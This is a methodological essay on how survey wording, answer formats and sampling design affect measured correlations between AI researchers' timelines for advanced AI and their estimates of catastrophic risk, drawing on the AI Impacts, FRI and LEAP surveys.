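# Measurement problems in studying how beliefs about AI risk go together

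## What is being correlated, and which surveys supply the data

For more than a decade, research groups have asked AI researchers and forecasters when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive and how likely it is to cause human extinction or a disaster on that scale. People in the field call an answer to the first question a timeline. According to a common account, people who expect advanced AI soon also expect catastrophe, people who expect it late think the danger is overblown, and hardly anyone holds another combination of views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and concluded that they cluster into two opposed worldviews.

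The package account claims that the two answers are correlated across people and that people divide into camps with few in between. Either claim can be true without the other, so they need different evidence. Both rest on survey answers, which differ from what people believe in ways that can create a pattern or hide one.

### Correlation without camps

Covariance measures whether two answers depart from their averages in the same direction. Take each respondent's timeline score X and risk estimate Y, and average a product over all respondents:

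Cov(X, Y) = average of (X − mean of X) × (Y − mean of Y)

Someone who is above average on both answers, or below average on both, contributes a positive product. The total depends on the units (years or decades, percentages or fractions), so statisticians divide it by the standard deviations of the two answers, the usual measure of their spread. The result is the correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A higher timeline score here always means a shorter timeline, so a positive correlation means that short timelines and high risk go together.

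In a hypothetical scatter plot, each dot is one respondent, with the timeline score on the horizontal axis and the risk estimate on the vertical axis. The dots form a single tilted ellipse with a correlation of 0.8, densest in the middle and sparser towards both ends. Worried people with short timelines are at the upper right and relaxed people with long timelines are at the lower left, with no clear boundary between the two groups.

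Suppose instead that the dots form two round clusters, at the lower left and the upper right. Their centres are four standard deviations apart on each axis (counting only the spread within a cluster), and within each cluster the two answers are unrelated. The correlation is again 0.8. But halfway between the clusters the dots are less than 4% as dense as at either centre, whereas the ellipse is densest in the middle. Both plots are illustrations, and they can't be distinguished by the correlation alone. Real camps can also exist without any correlation. If the right-hand cluster were level with the left-hand one, the gap between them would remain, but the correlation would be zero.

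A cluster is a set of respondents with a thinly populated gap between them and the others. People at the far end of an ellipse are not a cluster, however strongly they hold their views. Wide disagreement isn't enough to show a cluster either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 survey on whether, by 2040, AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave only 30%. But every set of answers has a top quarter and a bottom quarter, and the remaining half of the experts may be spread quite evenly between them.

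### From a belief to a recorded answer

A simple model covers most of what can go wrong:

recorded answer = belief + effect of the wording + answering habit + random error

Suppose a researcher's settled view is a 6% chance of catastrophe. The wording of the question adds 2 points, her habit of choosing high numbers adds 3, and her mood that afternoon subtracts 1, so she writes 10%.

A recorded answer can reflect a person's belief, a tendency to write high numbers, and careless slips. Any of these parts of one answer can covary with any part of another, but only the covariance between beliefs bears on the package account. If some people tend to write higher numbers than others on both questions, this adds to the covariance regardless of what they believe. Careless slips on one question are unrelated to the answers on the other, so on average they don't change the covariance, but they widen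 the spread of the answers and so shrink the correlation.

Analysts also see the model's sum only for people who reply, and most people the surveys contact do not reply.

"Belief" is the most debatable term in the model. In the largest of these surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), only 7.6% of respondents reported having thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, and 10.3% about its social impacts. Many of the others may have no settled figure in mind. Their "belief" is better understood as the average answer they would give if a researcher could ask them many times and wipe their memory in between.

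### Within groups and between groups

Respondents come from different countries, professions and social circles. Once an analyst sorts them into groups, the covariance in the whole sample splits exactly into two parts:

Cov(X, Y) = average covariance within groups + covariance of the group averages

Larger groups count for more in both parts. The within-group part tells how the answers move together among people of the same kind. The between-group part tells whether a group with shorter timelines on average also has higher risk estimates on average. Four invented respondents are enough to show how far the two can diverge:

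| Respondent | Group | Timeline score (0 to 10, higher = sooner) | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 20% |
| 2 | A | 4 | 10% |
| 3 | B | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | B | 8 | 30% |

Within each group, the person with the shorter timeline gives the lower risk, and the covariance is −5. The group averages are 3 and 15% for A, and 7 and 35% for B, with a covariance of +20. The within-group and between-group covariances add up to +15, a correlation of 0.6 in the whole sample. An analyst who looked only at that correlation would report that short timelines go with high risk, although the opposite holds within each group.

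Real samples contain differences of this sort. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods notes that 2023 respondents who did their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI earlier in aggregate and gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment. This difference tends to push the overall correlation up, whatever the relation inside each region. The regions may well hold different views, so the increase isn't an error, but its size depends on how many people from each region are in the sample.

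### The surveys

The AI Impacts series is the largest source. Its staff contact people who have recently published at leading AI venues. They drew on two venues in the 2016 and 2022 rounds and have drawn on six since 2023. AI Impacts published the December 2024 round in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report from Portfolio, gives 2,052 replies for that round, of which 1,580 were included in the analysis.

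Besides HLMI, AI Impacts asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Half of the respondents get timeline questions in the fixed-years format and give the probability that a milestone will arrive within set numbers of years. The other half get the fixed-probabilities format and give the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Both formats produce three pairs of a year and a probability, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and an analyst has to fit a curve through them. A correlation needs a single number per person, such as the year at which that curve crosses 50%, so the answers have to be processed before they can be correlated.

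The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) supplies three smaller or newer sources. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts) estimated the chance that AI and other dangers would end humanity by 2100. FRI's adversarial collaboration brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not, to find out what they disagreed about. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on the third source, LEAP, a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public that FRI began surveying monthly in 2025.

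Rob Bensinger's survey of 2021 went to people who worked on long-term risk from AI.

| Survey | Year | Who answered | Number | What they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | Authors at two AI venues | 352 | Timelines for HLMI and FAOL; how good or bad HLMI would be |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | Authors at two AI venues | 738 | The same, plus questions on extinction |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | The same, plus a question on extinction within 100 years |
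| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Authors at six AI venues | 1,580 analysed | Timelines and extinction, much as in 2023 |
| Field | Published 2025 | Academics, industry staff, AI safety researchers | 111 | Agreement with nine statements; when people should build AGI |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters; subject experts; general existential-risk experts | 88; 59; 15 | Chance of extinction by 2100, from AI and other causes |
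| FRI adversarial collaboration | Published 2024 | People worried about AI and sceptics | 22 | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100; reasons for disagreement |
| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | Since 2025 | Experts, superforecasters, the public | Varies by month | AI capabilities, adoption and effects |
| Bensinger | 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 | Two questions on existential risk |

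Several of these surveys bear on the package account less directly than their reputation suggests. Bensinger didn't ask about timelines, so his data can only show how two risk estimates go together. Field's results include a variable labelled "timelines", but it records when respondents think people *should* build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A respondent who expects AGI in three years and wishes nobody would ever build it scores at the far "late" end. The closest thing to a forecast in his questionnaire is the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", but respondents may disagree with it either because they think AGI is close or because they think distant dangers deserve attention too.

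LEAP's results need similar care. In one scenario question, panelists predicted what share of their fellow panelists would later say that AI progress had been "rapid". According to a comment on the launch post *Introducing LEAP*, FRI at first reported the average answer, 23%, as an ordinary probability, then restored the original wording in response to criticism. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that in late spring 2026 FRI also asked experts and forecasters directly for the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population.

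Averages from successive surveys cannot show whether the people with the shortest timelines worry most about risk, because that requires each person's answers to both questions. Grace and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date at which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Portfolio reports that in the next round the HLMI date moved another five years earlier, to 2042, while the median answer to the general question on extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. Shorter timelines therefore came with lower risk estimates the first time and higher ones the second, though the risk questions were worded differently.

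### Which pairs of answers exist

To correlate two beliefs, an analyst needs people who answered questions about both. AI Impacts limits how many people do so in its surveys, because it keeps the questionnaire short by putting most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. At each stage of the survey, respondents are randomly assigned a question or variant, independently of their assignments at other stages. The exception is the format of the timeline questions, since respondents who start with fixed years or fixed probabilities keep that format throughout.

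The extinction questions are the clearest case. In 2023 everyone was asked to divide 100% among five possible long-run impacts of HLMI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person was then asked one of three further questions. The first was about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the second counted only cases where humans are unable to control AI, and the third counted only the next 100 years. Because nobody answered more than one of the three, it is impossible to calculate how strongly answers to the 100-year version correlate with answers to the first version, and a sample ten times larger with the same design would not help.

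Other pairs do exist, in very unequal numbers. Grace and colleagues give the number of usable answers to each question, and independent draws then imply roughly how many people answered any two. The following counts are arithmetic from those figures:

| | Long-run impact (2,704) | Extinction, no time limit (1,321) | Loss of control (661) | Within 100 years (655) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI timeline (1,714) | 1,670 | 815 | 410 | 405 |
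| FAOL timeline (774) | 750 | 370 | 185 | 180 |

Using a single timeline format halves these numbers again, leaving about 90 people who answered both the FAOL question and the question about extinction within 100 years. The samples are even smaller for specific tasks, such as folding laundry. Each respondent gave timelines for only four of the 39 tasks, and each task drew around 250 answers, so a correlation between one task and the 100-year question would include only about 60 of the 2,778 respondents. In 2022, only 149 people answered the extinction question that had no time limit, so any correlation with it from that year can include at most 149 people.

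Questions are assigned at random, so the people who received both questions in a pair are a random sample of all respondents. The missing answers therefore make a correlation less precise but do not bias it in the way that refusals can. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can compute the correlation between two questions that some respondents both received.

The search for clusters is affected more, because a gap between camps shows up most clearly when an analyst knows each person's answers to many questions, and the AI Impacts survey by design asked each person only a scattered subset of its questions. Field asked everyone about all nine of his statements. His survey of 111 people can therefore show how a whole set of opinions goes together, which the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 cannot, though it has far fewer respondents who could fall between any two camps.

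## How wording and answer format change the estimates

A person with one settled belief can give quite different answers depending on how a question is worded and what kind of answer it allows. When the difference between two versions of a question shouldn't affect the answer, the gap between the responses is a framing effect. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning the versions within one sample, so that any gap too large for chance must come from the versions. AI Impacts does this in its surveys, and its *FAQ* lists inconsistency across framings first among the surveys' limitations. Framing effects change the level of the estimates, and they can also change correlations if they move some people's answers more than others'.

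### Tasks or occupations

The largest gap in the AI Impacts timelines is between people who answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, and people who answered about full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation. Both questions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both are about what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it. Grace and colleagues averaged the forecasts of the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI in 2023 and got a 50% chance by 2047. For the 774 people who answered about FAOL, the average reached 50% in 2116.

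If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, these dates are the wrong way round. Machines that outdo people at every task would also outdo them at every occupation, so FAOL could come before HLMI or together with it, but never after it. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and admit that they do not know the reason. The gap also appeared in both earlier rounds:

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
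|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) depends on which probability is compared. In the 2023 survey, the average forecasts reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, only ten years apart. Adamczewski recomputed the curves and found that they reach 80% in 2110 for HLMI and in 2843 for FAOL, 733 years apart. He also found a gap in the answers before any curve-fitting. When AI Impacts asked for the number of years until a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. When it asked for the probability within 20 years, the medians were 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

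The two questions arguably ask about different things. Only respondents asked about HLMI are told to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Someone who thinks a war might halt research has to allow for it in a FAOL forecast but can leave it out of an HLMI forecast. The FAOL question also comes at the end of a sequence. Respondents first say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated and give a date for it. They therefore have a hard case in mind when they reach FAOL, which can't happen before that occupation is automated. People who go straight to HLMI may picture typical tasks and forget the difficult ones.

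Respondents may also reject the idea that an occupation is only the sum of its tasks. A surgeon has to decide what to do next and answer for the result, so a respondent might doubt that a machine that could do each task could do the whole job.

The instruction about disruption probably explains little, since it could move the answer from 20 years to 70 only if a respondent thought a long halt to science was very likely. The sequence of occupations is a more likely explanation. AI Impacts could test it by putting the FAOL question first for a random half of the people who receive it. The test would not show which date is closer to what researchers believe, because a reminder of hard cases may correct an oversight as easily as it creates a bias.

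In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median time remaining would be 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years given for a 50% chance of HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, since each answer covers a single research area and the calculation assumes a constant pace.

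Adamczewski pools the answers to both wordings and takes the median forecast, where Grace and colleagues took the mean, and gets a 50% chance by 2073. He also found that other writers have reported the HLMI result far more widely than the FAOL result, so most readers who know of a timeline from AI researchers know the HLMI date, which is much earlier.

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

The answer format has a smaller effect on timelines, but this effect is harder to explain away because both halves of the sample forecast the same event under the same definition. In the 2023 sample, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years in the half given fixed probabilities and after 34 years in the half given fixed years. The fixed-years format also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

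The same thing happens with single occupations, such as Adamczewski's example of the retail salesperson. Among people who gave probabilities for set years, the median answer for 2043 was a 50% chance that machines could do the job. Of those who instead gave years for set probabilities, only about 15% put the 50% chance later than 2043.

Grace and colleagues don't offer a cause. One possibility is that the formats give doubters different ways to express their doubt. In the fixed-years format, a person who thinks full automation is impossible can answer 0% for all three years, and at least 15% of respondents gave FAOL a 0% chance even within 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, the same person has to name the year in which the chance reaches 90%, which assumes that it eventually will. Some people responded with extremely distant dates, so the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was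 about 784,000 years, although the median was 70. The set years may also influence answers, because a respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may think the researchers expect the event in that range and spread low, middling and high probabilities across it.

The 17-year difference between the formats is larger than the well-known 13-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts can still measure shifts between rounds because it gives each format to half of the sample every time. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. But anyone who compares an AI Impacts date with one from a survey that used only one format may mistake a difference in format for a difference in opinion.

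### Three versions of the extinction question

Changes of wording that should have mattered made oddly little difference to estimates of extinction risk. AI Impacts gives 2023 medians of 5% for the broad question about extinction or disempowerment through AI, 10% for the version limited to loss of control, and 5% for the version limited to the next 100 years.

Every extinction through loss of control is also an extinction through AI, so a coherent person must obey the rule

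P(extinction through loss of control) ≤ P(extinction through AI)

If everyone answers coherently, the median answer about loss of control should be no higher than the median answer to the broad question, because random assignment makes the groups that answered the different versions alike, apart from chance. Instead, it was twice as high, as it had been in 2022.

Rounding could explain part of this. Many people answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share answering 5% or less falls from just over half to just under half. A small chance difference between two samples could cause that, though it would have to happen in the same direction in both years. Even then, it's strange that the narrower question didn't get clearly lower answers, because it leaves out deliberate misuse, such as using AI to design a pathogen, which many people count among the main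 dangers.

Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. People can judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer statement that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys and wrote the FAQ, takes the similar medians as a sign of robustness. She argues that if the median is 5% for the next 100 years, it must be at least 5% for all time. The median for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes is also 5%, so the claim that researchers see at least a 5% risk doesn't depend on one wording. This reasoning is sound if respondents are coherent. But the medians would fit equally well if respondents had only a rough feeling that the risk is small but serious, and wrote 5% or 10% whatever the scope of the question.

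### Percentages or "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found a far larger effect when it surveyed the public for comparison with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert in the tournament gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. FRI put similar questions to 912 college graduates recruited through the website Prolific, and their median was 5%. For extinction caused by AI, their median was 2%, compared with 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his first thought was that FRI could have skipped the experts and asked random people on the internet (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *#200*).

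FRI then asked the same people the question in a different form. It showed them about ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing heads (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
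| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Critics of AI surveys usually cite the figures in the first row, which cover extinction from any cause. The median for AI alone fell almost as steeply when people answered in odds instead of percent. Oddly, the ratio of the AI median to the overall median changed little, from two fifths in percent to half in odds.

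A ratio of medians can make a change of mind look more widespread than it was. Suppose 100 people all say 5% at first, then 51 switch to 1 in 15 million and 49 don't change their answer. The median falls by a factor of 750,000, but the mean only from 5% to about 2.5%. The two medians therefore show that at least half of FRI's respondents gave tiny probabilities the second time, but not how the rest answered.

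FRI changed the answer format and the examples at the same time. It also asked the same people a second time, with no comparison group who answered twice in percent, so we can't tell from its result how much of the fall came from each change. Readers who commented on FRI's announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought the format alone would have a large effect, because people see odds used for lotteries and other long shots, and percentages used for elections and similar events with chances between 5% and 95%. Another suspected that a list of very rare events would lower answers in any format. A third proposed an experiment that could separate the two effects by giving some people rare events in percent (0.0003% for lightning) and others common events in odds (1 in 6 for a roll of a die, 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident).

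FRI later ran a variant that removed the rarest events from the list of examples. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people turned out to be just choosing the lowest number on offer. The examples seem to have determined their answers. Karger thinks these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or they may be choosing the lowest number to say that the risk is tiny, with no particular number in mind. If they have no particular number in mind, "1 in 30 million" doesn't measure their belief any better than "2%" did.

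Examples can also improve an estimate. In the interview, Rodriguez guessed that a person's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After Karger mentioned the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. He put the true figure for stings at around 1 in 50,000. This was a single demonstration, but researchers can test answer formats in a similar way, by checking answers about stings and lightning against records. Karger said in 2024 that his colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind. Forecasts collected so far from a few hundred people suggested that some formats gave more accurate answers for rare events, though Karger didn't yet know whether that would hold up.

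Grace doubts that the effect extends to AI researchers. A researcher who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and feels bound to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, so 5 would be a strange choice. Many researchers also give much higher figures, and if 5% means almost nothing, it is hard to say what 10% or 50% means. If the effect did extend to researchers, she would expect people to lower their estimates as they think more about the subject and come across other rare events. Yet researchers who have thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. Finally, even if the effect does extend to researchers, nobody has shown that answers given as odds are more reliable.

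Her first reason is weaker than it looks, because FRI's respondents also had a median of 5% before they switched to odds. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist when a journalist asked her for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and then said "maybe like 15%". The comparison by amount of thought is better evidence, but people who find the danger negligible have little reason to keep thinking about it, so they may be scarce among those who have thought about it a great deal.

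An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public. A reader agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be very large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, that would be consistent with everything the employee said and still transform the results.

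Only an experiment on experts can settle this. FRI had not run one by the time of Karger's September 2024 interview. Grace knew of only one observation of the effect when she wrote her FAQ, around the time the 2023 survey appeared in a journal in October 2025.

### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

A set of informal polls showed a milder version of the same influence. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Respondents gave the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment. They typed into a text box, moved a slider or clicked one of several buttons with ranges. Across all versions, the mean was 24% and the median was 11%.

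People who used the buttons gave substantially lower probabilities than people who typed their answer in a text box. Nathan Young, who ran the polls with Grace, suggested that this was because two of the buttons read "<1%" and "1-5%", which made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. If he is right, the buttons worked like FRI's list of rare events, by showing people which answers a reasonable person might give.

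To average answers given by button, an analyst also has to replace each range with a single number. AI Impacts used roughly the geometric mean of the two ends when it calculated how far people's estimates moved during the poll. For a button marked 5-25%, that gives about 11%, whereas the midpoint is 15%. Part of any difference between buttons and other formats can therefore come from how the analyst converts the ranges.

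The input type also affected how stable the answers were. Respondents gave their probability again after reading an argument, and those with a slider changed it more often, in both directions. Grace attributes this to the difficulty of selecting the same point twice. People with buttons changed their answers about as often as people with a text box, even though their changes registered only if they chose a different range. Grace calls the project small and scrappy and says it involved no careful analysis, so these results are best treated as ideas to test in a proper experiment.

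Polls of the public give very different estimates even when they all ask for percentages. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median of around 15% among Americans for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. FRI's median for the same outcome and date was 2%. Respondents weren't randomly assigned to the two polls, and FRI's were all college graduates, so the difference can't be attributed to framing. It is still a reason not to treat either median as the public's opinion.

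### The scenario question in LEAP

In November 2025 a dispute began over LEAP's scenario question, which had only one version. Panelists read three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and predicted what share of the panel would later choose each as the best match.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the survey's slow scenario is ambitious. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and some homes have robots that make coffee and load the dishwasher. Panelists who expected less had no lower option to choose. Bouchard worried that this would pull everyone's forecasts upwards. She also noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household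 robot until mid-2032.

Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP report, replied that the words "best matching" address this, because a panelist who expects stagnation can still pick the slow scenario as the nearest. He added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true, and that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long questionnaire, which also harms the quality of answers. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI, noted that the average expert gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most experts didn't seem to find it far off as a lower bound on progress. He conceded that an option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have been better.

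Bouchard replied to Tereick that if the slow scenario had received 95%, its defenders could have said that panelists had seen through the framing. If a high figure and a low figure can both be used as evidence against a framing effect, neither is evidence, and only asking a second version of the question can reveal the effect. She cited the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL, which she said nobody could have detected from the HLMI answers alone. Murphy thought it reasonable to dispute that tasks and occupations are the same thing, but he agreed that framing always matters to some extent. He said that LEAP includes tests of framing and that FRI would publish the results.

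The other half of the dispute was about FRI's original claim that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. A predicted share of votes is a different quantity, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows with an example that runs roughly as follows. A panelist believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to say "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect is

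0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

So her belief of 23% becomes an answer of 36%, which is her best answer because FRI penalises the squared distance from the true share. If FRI penalised the plain distance, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Nor can we reliably infer a panelist's belief from her answer. She may answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel completely, or because she thinks the panel votes at random between "rapid" and everything else.

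Few people work through such a calculation during a survey. The question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages, and titotal suspects that many panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. David Mathers, a forecaster who took part, said he had misunderstood the question. The answers probably mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel, in unknown proportions.

FRI corrected its wording but defended the design, because it will be able to count the panelists' votes and reward accurate predictions of the result, even if people never agree on whether progress up to 2030 was "rapid". Karger added that the method separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from the opinion he expects of his peers. He also objected to calling the error important, because the report has five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that one flawed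 question out of 18 doesn't undermine the whole report, but considers it a key question because few of the others deal with AI progress in general. titotal suggests asking panelists for their own probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and adding a question about the panel's vote that FRI can score.

### Size and replication

The table lists the effects from the largest to the smallest, with the two that lack a figure at the end.

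| Comparison | Size | How often researchers have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Percent against "1 in X" with rare events as examples | Medians 600,000 to 750,000 times lower | Once, with the public; no random assignment |
| HLMI against FAOL | Nearly four times as long until a 50% chance (24 and 93 years) | 2016, 2022 and 2023 |
| Fixed probabilities against fixed years, for HLMI | Twice as long until a 50% chance (17 and 34 years) | 2016, 2022 and 2023 |
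| Extinction through AI against extinction through loss of control | Median of 5% against 10%, where the second should not be higher | 2022 and 2023 |
| Text box or slider against buttons | "Substantially" lower with buttons | One set of informal polls |
| Floor of the LEAP scenarios | Unknown | Never tested |

The effect of asking about fixed years has the strongest evidence. AI Impacts has found it in three rounds with random assignment, and no difference in meaning can explain it. The gap between HLMI and FAOL has recurred just as regularly, but some of it may reflect a real difference between the questions. The reversal on loss of control has appeared twice and may be partly due to rounding. The fall to 1 in 15 million is far too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear and nobody knows whether it would occur among experts.

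The December 2024 round could add a fourth observation for the two timeline effects and a third for the reversal, but the results that Portfolio reported aren't enough to tell whether these patterns persisted. Testing the timeline effects would require the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) and separate dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) under the two answer formats. Testing the reversal would require the median for loss of control, which would have to exceed the 10% on the general extinction question for the reversal to hold.

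## How differences in wording change a correlation

Even a very large framing effect can leave a correlation unchanged. Suppose three people expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 10, 20 and 40 years and put the risk of extinction at 20%, 10% and 5%. If a new wording doubles their timelines to 20, 40 and 80 years, the average also doubles, but the person with the shortest timeline is still the most worried and the correlation is the same. Halving everyone's risk estimate wouldn't change the correlation either.

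The trouble starts when an analyst pools people who saw different wordings. Two respondents with the same belief then give different answers, and that difference enters the calculation. To see its effect, sort respondents by the wording they saw and split the covariance into its within-group and between-group parts. With two wordings and half the sample in each,

between-group covariance = ¼ × (gap in average timeline score) × (gap in average risk estimate)

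Timelines are easiest to handle as the natural logarithm of the number of years, with the sign reversed so that a higher score still means a shorter timeline. Doubling a timeline then lowers the score by 0.69, whether it goes from 10 years to 20 or from 40 to 80.

### Two wordings of one question

AI Impacts randomly assigns the format of its timeline questions but asks everyone for risk in percent. Random assignment gives both halves the same average risk estimate, apart from chance. One of the two gaps is therefore zero, and so is the between-group covariance. The timeline format can't create a correlation between timelines and risk. It can only weaken one, because it spreads out the timeline answers:

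pooled correlation = correlation within each wording ÷ √(1 + d²/4)

Here d is the gap between the averages for the two wordings, divided by the standard deviation among people who saw the same wording. The table is an illustration that takes the gaps from the surveys but assumes a correlation of 0.40 within each wording, an equal number of people seeing each wording, and standard deviations of 1 for timelines (in log years) and 3 for risk (in log-odds, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p).

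| Difference in wording | d | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities or fixed years, for HLMI (17 and 34 years) | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| HLMI or full automation of labor (24 and 93 years) | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Percent or "1 in X", for extinction caused by AI (2% and 1 in 30 million) | 4.4 | 0.16 |

A format that doubles the typical timeline lowers the correlation by only 0.02, because respondents' timelines vary by much more than a factor of two. In the fixed-probabilities data that Adamczewski tabulates, the 15th and 85th percentiles for a 50% chance of HLMI are 7 and 50 years. If the natural logarithms of the timelines follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.95. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the same percentiles are 20 and 200 years, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the assumed value of 1 is realistic. The gap between wordings would have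 to be about 3.5 standard deviations to halve a correlation.

In the table, only the switch from percent to odds is that large. With a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds and a typical answer of 2%, about two thirds of people would answer between 0.1% and 29%, which is already a lot of disagreement. The switch moves the median by more than four times that standard deviation. The last row also assumes that a random half of the sample answers in odds, whereas FRI asked the same people in both formats.

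The loss of 0.02 is about equal to the standard error of a correlation of 0.40 among the roughly 1,670 people who answered both the HLMI question and the question about long-run impact. In smaller samples, sampling error affects the correlation far more than the format does.

Pooling the three extinction questions lowers the correlation even less. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives mean answers of 16.2% for the broad question, 19.4% for loss of control and 14.4% for the next 100 years. Even the difference between medians of 5% and 10% is only a quarter of a standard deviation on the assumed scale, so pooling all three would lower a correlation of 0.40 by about 0.002. An analyst who wants more respondents could therefore combine the three, provided that each has a similar correlation with timelines.

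### One format for several questions

Pooling has the opposite effect when the same respondents see the same format on both questions. In the AI Impacts surveys, respondents who are given fixed years for truck drivers are also given fixed years for surgeons, and they tend to give later dates for both. The difference between the two format groups therefore has the same sign on both questions, which makes the between-group covariance positive.

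If the format shifts both answers by d standard deviations,

pooled correlation = (correlation within each format + d²/4) ÷ (1 + d²/4)

Suppose two timeline answers have a correlation of 0.30 within each question format. If asking about fixed years doubles both timelines compared with the other format, the correlation in the pooled data is about 0.38. If it multiplies both by 3.9, the pooled correlation is 0.52. Two answers that are unrelated within each format would have pooled correlations of 0.11 and 0.31, respectively.

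Question format changes HLMI forecasts by close to a factor of two, but for some occupations its effect may be larger relative to the spread of opinion. For the retail salesperson, the median fixed-years forecast in Adamczewski's data falls at the 85th percentile of the fixed-probabilities answers, about one standard deviation above the middle on a bell curve. If both questions had a gap of that size, a correlation of 0.30 would become about 0.45.

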